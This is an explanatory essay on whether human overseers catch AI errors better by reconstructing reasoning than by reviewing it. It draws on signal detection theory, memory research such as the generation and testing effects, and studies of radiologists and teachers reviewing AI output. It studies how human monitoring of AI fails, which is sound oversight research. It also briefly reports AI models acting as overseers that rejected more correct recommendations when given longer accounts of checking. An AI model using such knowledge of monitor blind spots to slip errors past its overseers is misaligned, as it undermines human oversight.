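# Does reconstructing an AI's reasoning make human overseers better at catching its errors than reviewing it?

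## What reconstructing and reviewing mean, and how to tell which works better

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning people to watch what the system produces and step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judges it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring, policing and health care.

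An overseer is the person who decides whether to accept, correct or stop an AI's output or action. In review, the overseer reads the AI's answer, explanation or record of steps and judges it without having to produce anything first. In reconstruction, the overseer produces some or all of the reasoning before judging. This could be a full solution, a missing step, the assumptions behind a plan, or a check the overseer designs.

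### One brain scan, handled both ways

Gaube and colleagues use the example of software that examines head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. Suppose the software reports no bleeding on one scan and adds that a bright spot deep in the brain is a harmless calcium deposit. (Fresh blood and calcium both look bright on CT.) Suppose also that it has missed a thin layer of blood along the inside of the skull.

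A radiologist who reviews the AI's reasoning opens the result, looks at the bright spot, agrees that it is calcium and signs. The explanation is correct about the spot, but she has no particular reason to look along the skull.

A radiologist who reconstructs reads the whole scan before she sees the software's result. She writes down a thin bleed on the left side, then opens the software's report. Her finding conflicts with the software's, so she has to work out which one is mistaken.

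This invented case may make reconstruction look better than it is. A thorough reviewer would have read the whole scan anyway. The second radiologist might have missed the bleed herself, or reported one that wasn't there. She almost certainly took longer, and the extra time matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) already describes human approval of every action in an AI agent's longer chains as impossible. Experiments are needed to measure how often each of these things happens.

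### How much the overseer has to produce

Reconstruction can range from slight to total. At the slight end, the overseer answers a few questions about the output before accepting it. *VibeJam* (2026), which describes a platform for studying people who build websites with AI agents, includes a small trial of this. An AI model wrote 27 questions about the finished sites, and users answered 76% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They scored 87.5% on questions about the site's features but only 62.5% on questions about which functions the code contained. The questions exposed a gap in what users had taken in, but none tested whether the code was correct, so an overseer could answer them all correctly and still miss a serious bug.

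Stating the output's assumptions takes more work. If an AI agent writes code that merges customer records sharing an email address, the code assumes that no two customers share one, so it will wrongly merge the records of a married couple who do. An overseer who has to write that assumption down has a fair chance of noticing the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. They were still reviewing, because the interface gave them the list, so the study doesn't show what happens when people must write it themselves.

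A designer can also withhold a step and leave the overseer to fill it in. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies close to this, in which 264 people found shortest paths through weighted graphs and 210 people corrected short texts. Everyone got a suggested solution, accompanied by a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation. The partial explanations made people less likely to accept incorrect suggestions. Cognitive forcing covers any design that makes a person think before seeing or accepting an AI's suggestion.

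Next is answer-first, where the overseer records an answer before seeing the AI's. The effort varies widely, since the answer may be a considered diagnosis or a three-second guess. An overseer who solves the whole problem blind cannot just guess, and must work from the original materials to a finished solution without seeing the AI's answer, explanation or selection of evidence.

Blind solving works only if the overseer can solve the problem. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people correctly judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. In that setting, a person who cannot write a proof or program may still be able to identify its assumptions.

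### An answer of one's own, or the AI's argument again

What overseers work on matters as well as how hard they work. Suppose one person derives her own answer from the scan, while another works equally hard to rebuild the AI's argument line by line. The first has an answer to compare with the AI's. The second understands the AI's argument better and may catch a step that does not follow, but she started from the AI's premises, so if the AI left out the edge of the skull, she will leave it out too.

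Researchers' categories do not always separate independent answers from those borrowed from the AI. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) contains a codebook for how students say they check AI answers. It usefully separates students who re-solve the problem after seeing the AI's response, those who only read through its steps, and those who solve the problem first and use the AI to check their work. But a student who works the problem using the AI's own steps still counts as having re-solved it, so that category includes both independent and borrowed answers. *Variation in Verification*, a 2025 study of AI models that check other models' work, distinguishes more sharply between a checker that works through the problem itself and one that only tests whether the given reasoning is consistent.

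Cognitive forcing has the same problem. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, points out that these designs withhold the machine's decision at first, but the explanatory material they offer is still only about that decision. A person can think hard about it without considering an alternative.

An article on human oversight in the magazine In-Mind imagines a medical AI, DocBot, that is right in 90% of cases and is overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. Suppose a doctor independently answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a bleed, and her mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's. In 100 cases, DocBot is wrong 10 times. The doctor disagrees with it in 8 of those, which exposes the errors, but in the other 2 she makes the same mistake and notices nothing. She is also wrong in 18 of the 90 cases that DocBot gets right. The two therefore disagree in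 26 cases, and DocBot is right in 18 of them.

A doctor who always sided with herself would therefore lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. She can use disagreements with DocBot to find the cases to recheck, but accuracy then depends on how well she resolves them. The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that her mistakes and DocBot's are unrelated. A doctor who has followed DocBot's argument will tend to go wrong on the same cases, so more of its errors will pass without any disagreement.

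### Misses, false alarms and sensitivity

Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Both terms describe what people do, not how they feel about the machine. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite knowing enough to spot it. One proposed cause of overreliance is automation bias, a tendency to follow a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. The AI Act names automation bias explicitly, and Laux and Ruschemeier examine the legal consequences of that in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Showing people more of the AI's reasoning is not certain to reduce overreliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) note in *To Trust or to Think* that explanations may even increase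 it.

Reducing overreliance can increase underreliance. An overseer who rejects every output never accepts a wrong one, but also rejects every correct one and is useless. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose handling this trade-off with signal detection theory, a framework psychologists developed for judgments made on noisy evidence. They treat an error in the AI's output as the signal and the overseer as its detector. The result then depends on two separate factors. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily the overseer reports an error given a certain amount of evidence for one. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either factor. Langer and colleagues also apply the account to unfair outputs, but somebody must first choose a standard of fairness,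 because without one there is no fact about which outputs the overseer should have flagged.

An overseer finds every output suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but a few look fine, and a few correct ones look odd. The overseer flags any output whose suspiciousness exceeds a personal threshold. A flagged wrong output is a hit, and the share of wrong outputs flagged is the hit rate, or catch rate. A flagged correct output is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

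Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas for d′ and for the position of the threshold, c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the overseer cannot tell the AI's errors from its correct work. The value of c is positive for an overseer who is slow to object and negative for one who objects readily.

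Now take two invented overseers who each judge the same 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, of 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Correct outputs flagged, of 90 | 5 | 30 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False alarm rate | 0.056 | 0.333 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.25 − (−1.59) ≈ 1.85 | 0.84 − (−0.43) ≈ 1.27 |
| Threshold c | 0.67 | −0.21 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 91 | 68 |

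B catches more errors but is worse at telling errors from correct work. If A became suspicious enough to raise 30 false alarms, A would catch about 9 of the 10 errors. If B cut back to 5 false alarms, B would catch fewer than 4. Shifting a threshold through training or instructions is usually easier than improving discrimination, so A is the better starting point.

A hospital choosing between them as they stand still has to weigh missed errors against false alarms. B misses 2 fewer errors but raises 25 more false alarms, which is a good trade if one missed error does more harm than about 12 false alarms. A missed brain bleed may well do that much harm, but a missed error in a product description on a shopping site clearly would not.

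The bottom row of the table shows why accuracy alone can mislead. Someone who accepted all 100 outputs unread would make 90 correct decisions, nearly as many as A and far more than B, without catching any errors.

Both overseers' scores are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. If A had caught 5 errors and B had caught 9, their d′ values would be about 1.59 and 1.71, and their ranking would reverse. The formula also doesn't work when a rate is 0 or 1, because z has no finite value there. Wixted describes a standard correction that would turn 10 catches out of 10 into a rate of 0.95. Finally, the formula assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs, which is often untrue of real data.

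Making people work before they accept an output could change either quantity. It might help them tell good answers from bad ones, or it might only make them warier. If they are only warier, they will catch more errors but also reject more good work, and reporting the catch rate alone will make this look like success.

The threshold can shift without a change in sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some worked without AI, some received a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. However, people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people working alone, while those who explored without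 a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people working alone. Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but did not protect against the shift. Because a "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme that was there, the results do not give a catch rate for AI errors.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift in the other direction, with AI models as the overseers. Five models judged recommendations accompanied by longer or shorter accounts of the checking supposedly done. They caught at least 99% of the errors regardless of length, but the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed. The two most advanced models changed little. These results don't show how people would behave, but a study that counted only caught errors would have missed the effect.

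### What a study has to measure

A study comparing review with reconstruction needs enough outputs that are known to be wrong. Errors that an AI makes naturally are the most realistic, but they may be scarce, and someone has to establish whether each output is correct. Researchers can instead plant errors, as Chen and colleagues did. They built each wrong recommendation to violate exactly one stated requirement and always included the evidence that exposed the violation. But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, and people may be more alert to errors in a test where half the answers are wrong than in their ordinary work.

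The study must also report what happened to the correct outputs, which many studies don't. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people's reliance on AI matches its correctness. Thirteen measured overreliance (accepting wrong outputs) and eight measured underreliance (rejecting correct ones), so at least five measured only overreliance. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI, so they are limited evidence about how a radiologist would use a real tool.

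Studies should also record how long decisions take. Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, against 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation. That is about 74 decisions an hour compared with 125. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends further measures, including mental load, the quality of the intervention and whether the situation recovered. Participants' own sense of their vigilance can't replace any of these measures. In a study of 36 people programming with an AI agent, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found differences between how vigilant people felt and how vigilant they were. Its earlier interviews and observations with 12 people suggested that people often don't notice their own lapses.

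Finally, a study needs to measure how well the person and the AI each do alone. Otherwise, an improvement under reconstruction could just mean that people had stopped using the AI, and readers couldn't tell whether a good joint score was lower than the AI's own. According to In-Mind's survey of the research, people and AI together rarely beat the AI alone.

Most existing experiments also can't show what reconstruction contributes, because of how they measure reliance on the AI. To tell whether the AI changed someone's mind, researchers need to know what that person thought beforehand, since a person who agrees with a wrong answer may have been about to give it anyway. So in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which is answer-first reconstruction. If every participant does this, the experiment has no plain-review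 group for comparison.

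## Memory and learning experiments: what producing something yourself improves

Memory researchers have long run a comparison that most AI studies lack, in which one group reads some material, another group produces it, and both take the same test. The group that produces the material usually does better. But the test measures memory, while an overseer has to notice errors, so how relevant these experiments are to oversight depends on how remembering material relates to noticing errors in it.

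### Reading a word or coming up with it

In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) tested whether people remember a word better when they come up with it themselves. Some earlier experiments had let people supply their own words, so people may have picked ones they found easy to remember. Slamecka and Graf avoided this problem by fixing the words in advance. In the reading condition, a card showed a complete pair, such as "rapid – fast". In the generating condition, it showed "rapid – f", and participants knew that the second word had to be a synonym, so nearly all of them said "fast". Everyone spoke both words aloud once. The two groups therefore said the same words and differed only in whether they read or generated the second one.

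In the first experiment, 24 students at the University of Toronto each worked through 100 cards, then tried to pick out, from sets of three, the words they had read or generated. Students who had generated the words recognised more of them than those who had read them, and were more confident in their correct choices. Psychologists call this advantage the generation effect. Four more experiments extended it to recall, to people who did both tasks, and to people who had no warning of a test. In the fifth experiment, which used rhyming pairs and five rounds of practice, people recalled 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of those they had read.

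Generating a word improved memory for that word but not clearly for the word that prompted it, even though a person has to pay attention to "rapid" to get from it to "fast". In a recognition test with rhyming pairs, people who had generated the second word remembered the first no better than readers did. A recall test was less clear-cut: people who had generated the second word recalled 53% of the first words, against 51% for readers, but there was no statistically reliable difference between the gains for the two words. If the pattern carries over to oversight, a radiologist who writes down her own finding will remember that finding better, but not necessarily the features of the scan that led her to it.

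Slamecka and Graf also excluded from scoring any item for which someone had generated the wrong word. This was reasonable because the median error rate in the first experiment was only 6%, and a wrong word has no counterpart in the reading condition. As a result, the experiment describes only people who produce correct answers, and overseers will often produce wrong ones.

In the second experiment, people marked each word they recognised as one they had generated or one they had read. They were right 74% of the time, though they had done both tasks just minutes earlier. An overseer who mixes her own notes with an AI's explanation and writes up the case that afternoon could easily misremember which conclusions she had reached independently.

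### How large the effect is and where it fails

*The generation effect* (Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues, 2007) combined 445 results from 86 studies and found that generating material had an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations over reading it, which means the average person who generated the material did better than roughly 66% of those who read it. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 310 experiments from 126 articles and found that people remembered about 58% of what they had generated and 48% of what they had read. Larger studies found smaller advantages, which can be a sign that experiments that found no advantage went unpublished, but extrapolating to a study of unlimited size still left a gain of 8 percentage points.

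The evidence that effort explains the benefit of producing something yourself is weak. McCurdy and colleagues compared easy generating tasks with hard ones and found nearly identical gains of 17.7 and 17.1 points. Each study defined difficulty differently, so effort may still matter in some way that these comparisons missed. But the result doesn't support making an overseer's job harder in the hope that difficulty alone will help.

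Part of the effect comes from how people divide their attention. Someone who generates some words and reads others may rehearse the generated ones and neglect the rest. The gain from generating was 14 points when the same people did both and 7 when separate groups did each. A hospital that required reconstruction for every scan would be more like the separate groups, so 7 is probably the fairer figure. The gain also shrank as the number of items grew, from 12 points with 25 or fewer to under 6 with more than 50.

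Hirshman and Bjork (1988), in *The Generation Effect*, proposed that generating a word strengthens both the word's own features and its link to the cue. They argued that no single factor could explain why the size of the effect varied between kinds of recall test. McCurdy and colleagues' results fit this account reasonably well. Generating helped by 14 points when people had to recognise a word, 13 when they recalled it from a cue and just under 10 when they recalled it without one. It gave no benefit for meaningless strings of letters, but a gain of 21 points for numbers, such as the answers to sums.

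The effect is least dependable in free recall, where people remember items without cues. It usually appears when people study generated and read words in one mixed list. *Instability in memory phenomena* (McDaniel and Bugg, 2008) describes a family of such advantages that disappear or reverse when each list contains only one kind of item. Karpicke and Zaromb (2010) give a likely reason. Generating makes people concentrate on each item separately, which disrupts their memory for the order of the list, and they rely on that order when they have no cues. In a 2015 experiment by Mulligan and Peterson, cited by McCurdy and colleagues, readers recalled more than generators immediately, but generators were slightly ahead two days later.

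Order matters in oversight too. To judge whether the ninth step of a proof follows from the fourth, a person needs to keep track of how the steps connect. Work that fixes her attention on one step at a time might make that harder. This is only a possibility, since word lists are very different from proofs.

Generating an item can also weaken memory for its fine visual detail. In McCurdy and colleagues' analysis, generating improved memory for where an item came from by 8 points but reduced memory for its font and colour by 5. The usual explanation is that generating directs people's attention to meaning, while reading leaves more of it on how the text looks. Some AI errors are small visual details of this kind, such as a missing minus sign or two swapped digits.

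People can also get better at remembering what they read. Those who knew that a test was coming remembered more of what they read than those who didn't (49% against 46%), while the warning made no difference to people who generated the items themselves. DeWinstanley and Bjork (2004), in *Processing strategies and the generation effect*, let people experience how much better they remembered generated items. The same people then read new material so much more effectively that the advantage of generating disappeared. Experiments should therefore compare reconstruction with the best reading that a trained and motivated reviewer can manage, because a comparison with skimming will exaggerate its benefit.

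Most of this research uses single words, but overseers read whole documents. *Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) analysed 129 results from experiments in which people restored missing letters in a text or reordered its scrambled sentences. The average advantage over reading the intact text was 0.41 standard deviations, and it remained when both groups had limited time. Studies published since 2000 found a weaker effect (0.28) than older ones (0.63).

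The average advantage was smallest in the conditions closest to oversight. It was 0.05 for texts of more than 900 words, based on only 12 results, and 0.03 when people verified statements or chose an answer in the final test instead of recalling the text, based on only 5. Text length no longer mattered once Schindler and Richter accounted for other differences between the studies, but the weak result for verification remained.

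### Difficulties that help and difficulties that don't

In 1994 the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulty" for a condition that makes learning harder at first but improves what people retain or can apply later. Examples include producing material yourself, spacing out practice sessions, and mixing different types of problem instead of practising one type at a time.

Bjork's theory, developed with Elizabeth Bjork, distinguishes how well established a memory is from how easily it comes to mind at a given moment. A phone number someone has just read comes to mind immediately but is forgotten by the evening. Recalling something with difficulty strengthens the memory more than recalling it with ease. People are therefore bad judges of their own learning, because a page they have just reread feels familiar and they mistake the familiarity for knowledge. A reviewer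 who has read an AI's explanation twice could make the same mistake.

The best-studied desirable difficulty is taking a test. In a typical experiment, everyone studies some material, then one group tries to recall it while the other studies it again for the same length of time. The recall group usually does better later, which psychologists call the testing effect. Rowland (2014), in *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention*, combined 159 results and found an average advantage of 0.50 standard deviations. Tests that required recall helped more than those that only required people to recognise the right answer. This supports the value of effort more than McCurdy and colleagues' analysis did.

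Testing and generating are similar, but Karpicke and Zaromb distinguish them by what the person is trying to do. In a test, people deliberately think back to something they studied, whereas a person completing "rapid – f" only needs to find a suitable word. An overseer who works out her own answer may be doing some of both, along with a good deal of reasoning that neither kind of experiment involves.

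Rowland's analysis also shows that whether the difficulty is worthwhile depends on how much people recalled at the first test and whether they saw the correct material again afterwards.

| First test | Advantage of testing over restudying, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Half or less recalled, correct material not shown again | 0.03 |
| 51–75% recalled, correct material not shown again | 0.29 |
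| More than 75% recalled, correct material not shown again | 0.56 |
| Correct material shown again, whatever the score | 0.73 |

Testing without feedback can put students at a disadvantage compared with rereading. Suppose a student has ten facts to learn and can recall four. The test strengthens those four, but she never sees the other six again, while a student who rereads the list sees all ten. Showing the tested student the right answers removes this disadvantage. McCurdy and colleagues point to research in which even a wrong guess was better than reading, as long as a correction followed.

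An overseer who fails to solve a problem gets no such correction. She next sees the AI's answer, which she is supposed to be checking. She may learn from it if it is right, but if it is wrong, she is in a weak position to object because she has just failed to find an alternative.

Even when people complete a task successfully, its difficulty helps only if it prompts useful thinking. In Schindler and Richter's analysis, people who read factual texts gained much more from reordering sentences (0.77) than from restoring letters (0.23). For stories, restoring letters appeared to help more, although that difference could have been due to chance. A proposed explanation is that stories already lead readers to connect events, so attention to individual words adds something new. Readers of factual texts focus on separate terms and facts, and reordering makes them work out how those fit together.

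An AI's explanation of a diagnosis or a program is a factual text. Asking an overseer to fill in missing words would probably accomplish little, even if it slowed her down. Asking her which steps depend on which others seems a better use of the time.

### From remembering to catching errors

The material in these memory experiments was correct, and participants were not asked to find errors. In Slamecka and Graf's study, nobody had to notice that "slow" is a bad synonym for "rapid". A participant who picked "diamond" out of "peer, diamond, critical" was deciding whether she had seen or produced the word before, while an overseer has to decide whether it is the right word, so a ten-point gain in memory can't be converted into a gain in catch rate.

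Memory helps with some checking. If an AI agent works in euros at step 3 and in dollars at step 31, only a person who remembers step 3 will notice. Remembering old cases also helps people build expertise, which matters because those who rely on AI may lose their skills. But the testing effect in Rowland's analysis was larger after a day or more (0.69) than within a day (0.41), and an overseer often has to decide within minutes.

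Reconstruction could help overseers with the output they are currently checking if trying to explain it makes them notice what they don't understand. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood the workings of things like zippers, flush toilets and locks. The participants then wrote out a step-by-step explanation and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts such as capital cities, for procedures and for the plots of films. People may be especially likely to overestimate their understanding of how things work because seeing the parts feels like knowing what they do.

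This is promising for oversight, since much of what AI systems produce is claims about how things work. But the participants found gaps in their own understanding of the zipper, which had nothing wrong with it. In the earlier example of code that merges customer records sharing an email address, an overseer who tries to explain the code may get stuck on how it determines that two records belong to one person, which would lead her straight to the mistake. She may just as easily get stuck on unfamiliar syntax that is correct. If she gets stuck equally often on good and bad code, she will become warier without getting any better at telling them apart.

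The overseer may also discover that she doesn't understand the code and approve it anyway. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who had to explain how a political policy would work rated their understanding lower and then took more moderate positions on it. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021 with larger samples. Their participants also rated their understanding lower, but their positions did not become more moderate. Political opinions are probably harder to shift than a judgment about someone else's code.

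Self-explanation, in which a learner explains each part of a text or solved problem to herself while reading it, is a second possible connection. In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded a small group of students as they studied solved physics problems. The students who went on to solve new problems well had explained more of the steps to themselves and had more often noticed when they failed to follow one. The weaker students tended to think they understood. All the students had chosen how much to explain, so in 1994 Chi and colleagues ran an experiment in which some schoolchildren explained each sentence of a passage on blood circulation while others read the passage twice. The children who explained learned more. A 2018 meta-analysis by Kiran Bisra and colleagues estimated that prompting people to self-explain improved learning by 0.55 standard deviations on average.

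Noticing that a step doesn't follow is close to what an overseer needs to do, so research on self-explanation is more relevant here than research on remembering word pairs. However, the students were studying correct solutions, so when a step seemed wrong, they had nearly always misunderstood it. A student should keep working until such a step makes sense, but an overseer who does the same with a faulty step may eventually convince herself that it is correct.

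Explaining can also draw attention away from exceptions. In a 2013 study, Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder had people learn to sort items into categories, and asked some of them to explain why each item belonged where it did. Explaining made them look for broad patterns, which slowed their learning of the correct categories when the patterns had exceptions. The errors of a good AI system are exceptions of this kind, a few bad outputs among many that follow the expected pattern.

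### Proofreading one's own text

One experiment in this literature did measure error detection. Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, had people spend 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later they looked for errors such as "student like" in place of "student life". One group proofread their own essays, another proofread a stranger's, and a third proofread a stranger's after first studying an error-free version of it.

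People found fewer errors in their own essays than in an unfamiliar one. The people who had studied the clean version found more errors, so knowing what the text should say helped, but having written it made errors harder to find. In a second experiment, people proofread two weeks after writing, and Daneman and Stainton concluded from the results that the problem was probably extreme familiarity rather than authorship itself. Writers know their sentences so well that they see what they meant to write instead of what is on the page.

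Producing her own version can help or hinder an overseer in catching errors. A radiologist who has read the scan herself resembles the group with the clean version, provided her reading is correct, because she can compare the AI's report with it. But Daneman and Stainton gave that group a reliable text, while she has to produce her own. An overseer who rewrites the AI's argument in her own words is closer to the essay writers, because she already knows how every sentence is supposed to end when she checks it.

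Typing errors are a special case because readers can see that "student like" is wrong without reasoning about it. Familiarity may do less harm when the error is a bad inference or missing evidence.

### Beginners learn more from reading a solution

Teachers face a version of the choice between review and reconstruction when they decide whether students should study solved problems or solve them themselves. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper gave algebra students pairs of problems. Some students got a worked solution to the first problem in each pair, while the others had to solve both. The students with worked solutions finished the practice faster. They also solved later problems of the same type faster and with fewer mistakes, but had no advantage on problems of a different type.

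Sweller argues that beginners who try to solve a problem use their limited working memory to search for the next move, which leaves little for noticing what kind of problem it is or why a method works. A worked example removes the need to search.

The advantage of worked examples fades as people learn. In a 2001 study by Slava Kalyuga and colleagues, trade apprentices learning to program control circuits did better with worked examples at first. After more training, they did better by solving problems, because explanations of things they already knew only took up their attention. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect.

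It fits the generation and testing experiments better than it may appear to. Slamecka and Graf's students could nearly always find the missing word, and Rowland found almost no advantage for people who recalled half the material or less and never saw it again. In both cases, producing the answer helps people who can mostly succeed at it. An overseer's expertise also varies from one output to the next. A cardiologist may be able to form her own view of a heart scan but unable to write the statistical code an AI used to analyse a hundred of them.

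Teachers often remove steps from a worked example one at a time as the student improves. A similar method could suit an overseer who can't produce a full solution but can supply a missing step. The method assumes that the remaining steps are correct. In 2007, Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl tested what happens when they aren't by mixing wrong solutions into the examples given to students of probability. Students who already knew something about the subject benefited, but those who knew little did better with correct solutions only. That is discouraging for overseers who know less than the AI, since they have to work with solutions that might be wrong.

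### Explaining a claim makes it easier to believe

Research on belief gives a strong reason for overseers to form their own answer rather than rebuild the AI's argument. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues gave people a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain an event from later in the patient's life, such as a suicide. The researchers then told them that the event was invented and that nobody knew what had happened to the patient. People who had explained an event still considered it more likely than people who hadn't. Explaining an event also made it seem more likely to people who had known from the start that it was hypothetical.

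Derek Koehler reviewed many experiments in 1991 and found that explaining why a claim might be true, or just imagining that it is, tends to make people more confident in it. He argues that people have to assume the claim temporarily to explain it. While they do, they see the problem in terms of that claim, read ambiguous evidence as favouring it and look for more supporting evidence. This effect persists after they stop explaining.

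A radiologist who had to write down why the AI was right to call the bright spot calcium would mention the spot's position, its density and the patient's age. All of that may be true, but none of it concerns the missed bleed, and she would now have three arguments of her own for signing off.

This seems to contradict the zipper experiments, in which explaining made people less confident. Plausibly, the effect depends on whether the attempt succeeds. Few people can explain a lock from memory, and they are surprised when they fail, which lowers their confidence. But almost anyone can find something in a troubled life that would account for a suicide, and they are persuaded because it was easy to find. If that is right, asking an overseer to explain an AI's answer while she can see the AI's own explanation is a bad design, because she will nearly always succeed, whether or not the answer is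 correct.

When people read studies on both sides of an issue, they normally judge the one that agrees with them to be better and come away more convinced than before. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a remedy for this bias. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one with results on each side. Telling participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no real difference. Others were told to "consider the opposite" by asking themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had come out on the other side, and this removed the bias. In a second experiment, people had to find out whether a stranger had a particular personality, and considering the opposite made them less inclined to ask only questions that would confirm it.

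The failure of the plain instruction matters for oversight because telling people to stay alert is the easiest measure available. The participants needed a specific thing to do, probably because they thought they were already being fair.

Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had found something similar in 1980 with general knowledge questions. When people wrote down a reason why their chosen answer might be wrong, their confidence came closer to their accuracy. Writing down a reason why it might be right had no such effect, presumably because they had already thought of several. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman showed in 1995 that explaining any plausible alternative outcome, not just the exact opposite, reduced the bias.

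For the brain scan, the instruction might be: suppose that this patient does have a bleed, and say where it would be. The radiologist can't answer by going over the calcium again. She has to think about where blood collects and is easy to miss, and the inner edge of the skull is high on that list. She is producing something, but it isn't the AI's argument and it takes far less time than an independent report. (Some researchers have the AI argue for both answers instead, which saves the person the work and perhaps loses the benefit of doing it.)

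None of these experiments measured how often people catch a machine's mistakes or object to its correct work. Asking people to produce too much can also backfire. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna and colleagues asked people to list ways an event could have turned out differently, hoping to reduce their feeling that the outcome had been obvious all along. People who had to list ten found the outcome more inevitable than before. They struggled to think of ten and seem to have concluded that there weren't many. An overseer who has to list many possible errors could similarly end up more confident in a wrong answer than one who has to name two.

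## Experiments in which people review AI answers and explanations

### Verdicts without reasons

In the simplest kind of review, an AI gives a verdict without an explanation, and a person with the same evidence decides whether to accept it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms and placed each in one of the standard categories for how suspicious it looked. Each mammogram came with the category that an AI had supposedly chosen. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

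*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80% of mammograms when the AI suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose correctly for 82% and 46%, respectively. Experience gave some protection against wrong suggestions, but the most experienced radiologists still chose the wrong category for more than half of those mammograms.

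The researchers in this experiment made up the suggestions instead of using an AI, and a real tool would probably be wrong far less than 30% of the time. The percentages also compare different mammograms, so they don't show how well the same radiologists would have read those 12 without a suggestion. And a radiologist who picks the wrong category has not necessarily missed a cancer.

Review can still be worthwhile when people catch few of the AI's errors, if the AI makes few. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, in which radiologists working with a real AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. Their reading workload fell by 44%, and they raised false alarms no more often. The trial counted cancers found, so it doesn't show how often the radiologists corrected the AI.

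Doctors can also fail to benefit from an AI that is better than they are. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors failed to use a lot of good advice, either because they rejected it or because they never asked the right question.

Teachers in Greece had an easier task than the radiologists. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 teachers one student's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was too harsh for some exercises, which had four right answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for others, which had only one and deserved a 2. Half the teachers believed a colleague had given the grade, and half believed an AI had. All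 the teachers then gave their own grade.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away from the fair grade. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.38 points away on average if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

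Seeing a grade probably mattered more than how it was labelled. Even when teachers thought a harsh grade came from a colleague, they corrected only about half of the error, although they could have worked out the fair grade by counting up to five correct answers. Some may have disagreed that each answer deserved two points. No group graded the exercise without first seeing the grade of 5, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that number from the teachers' own views of the work.

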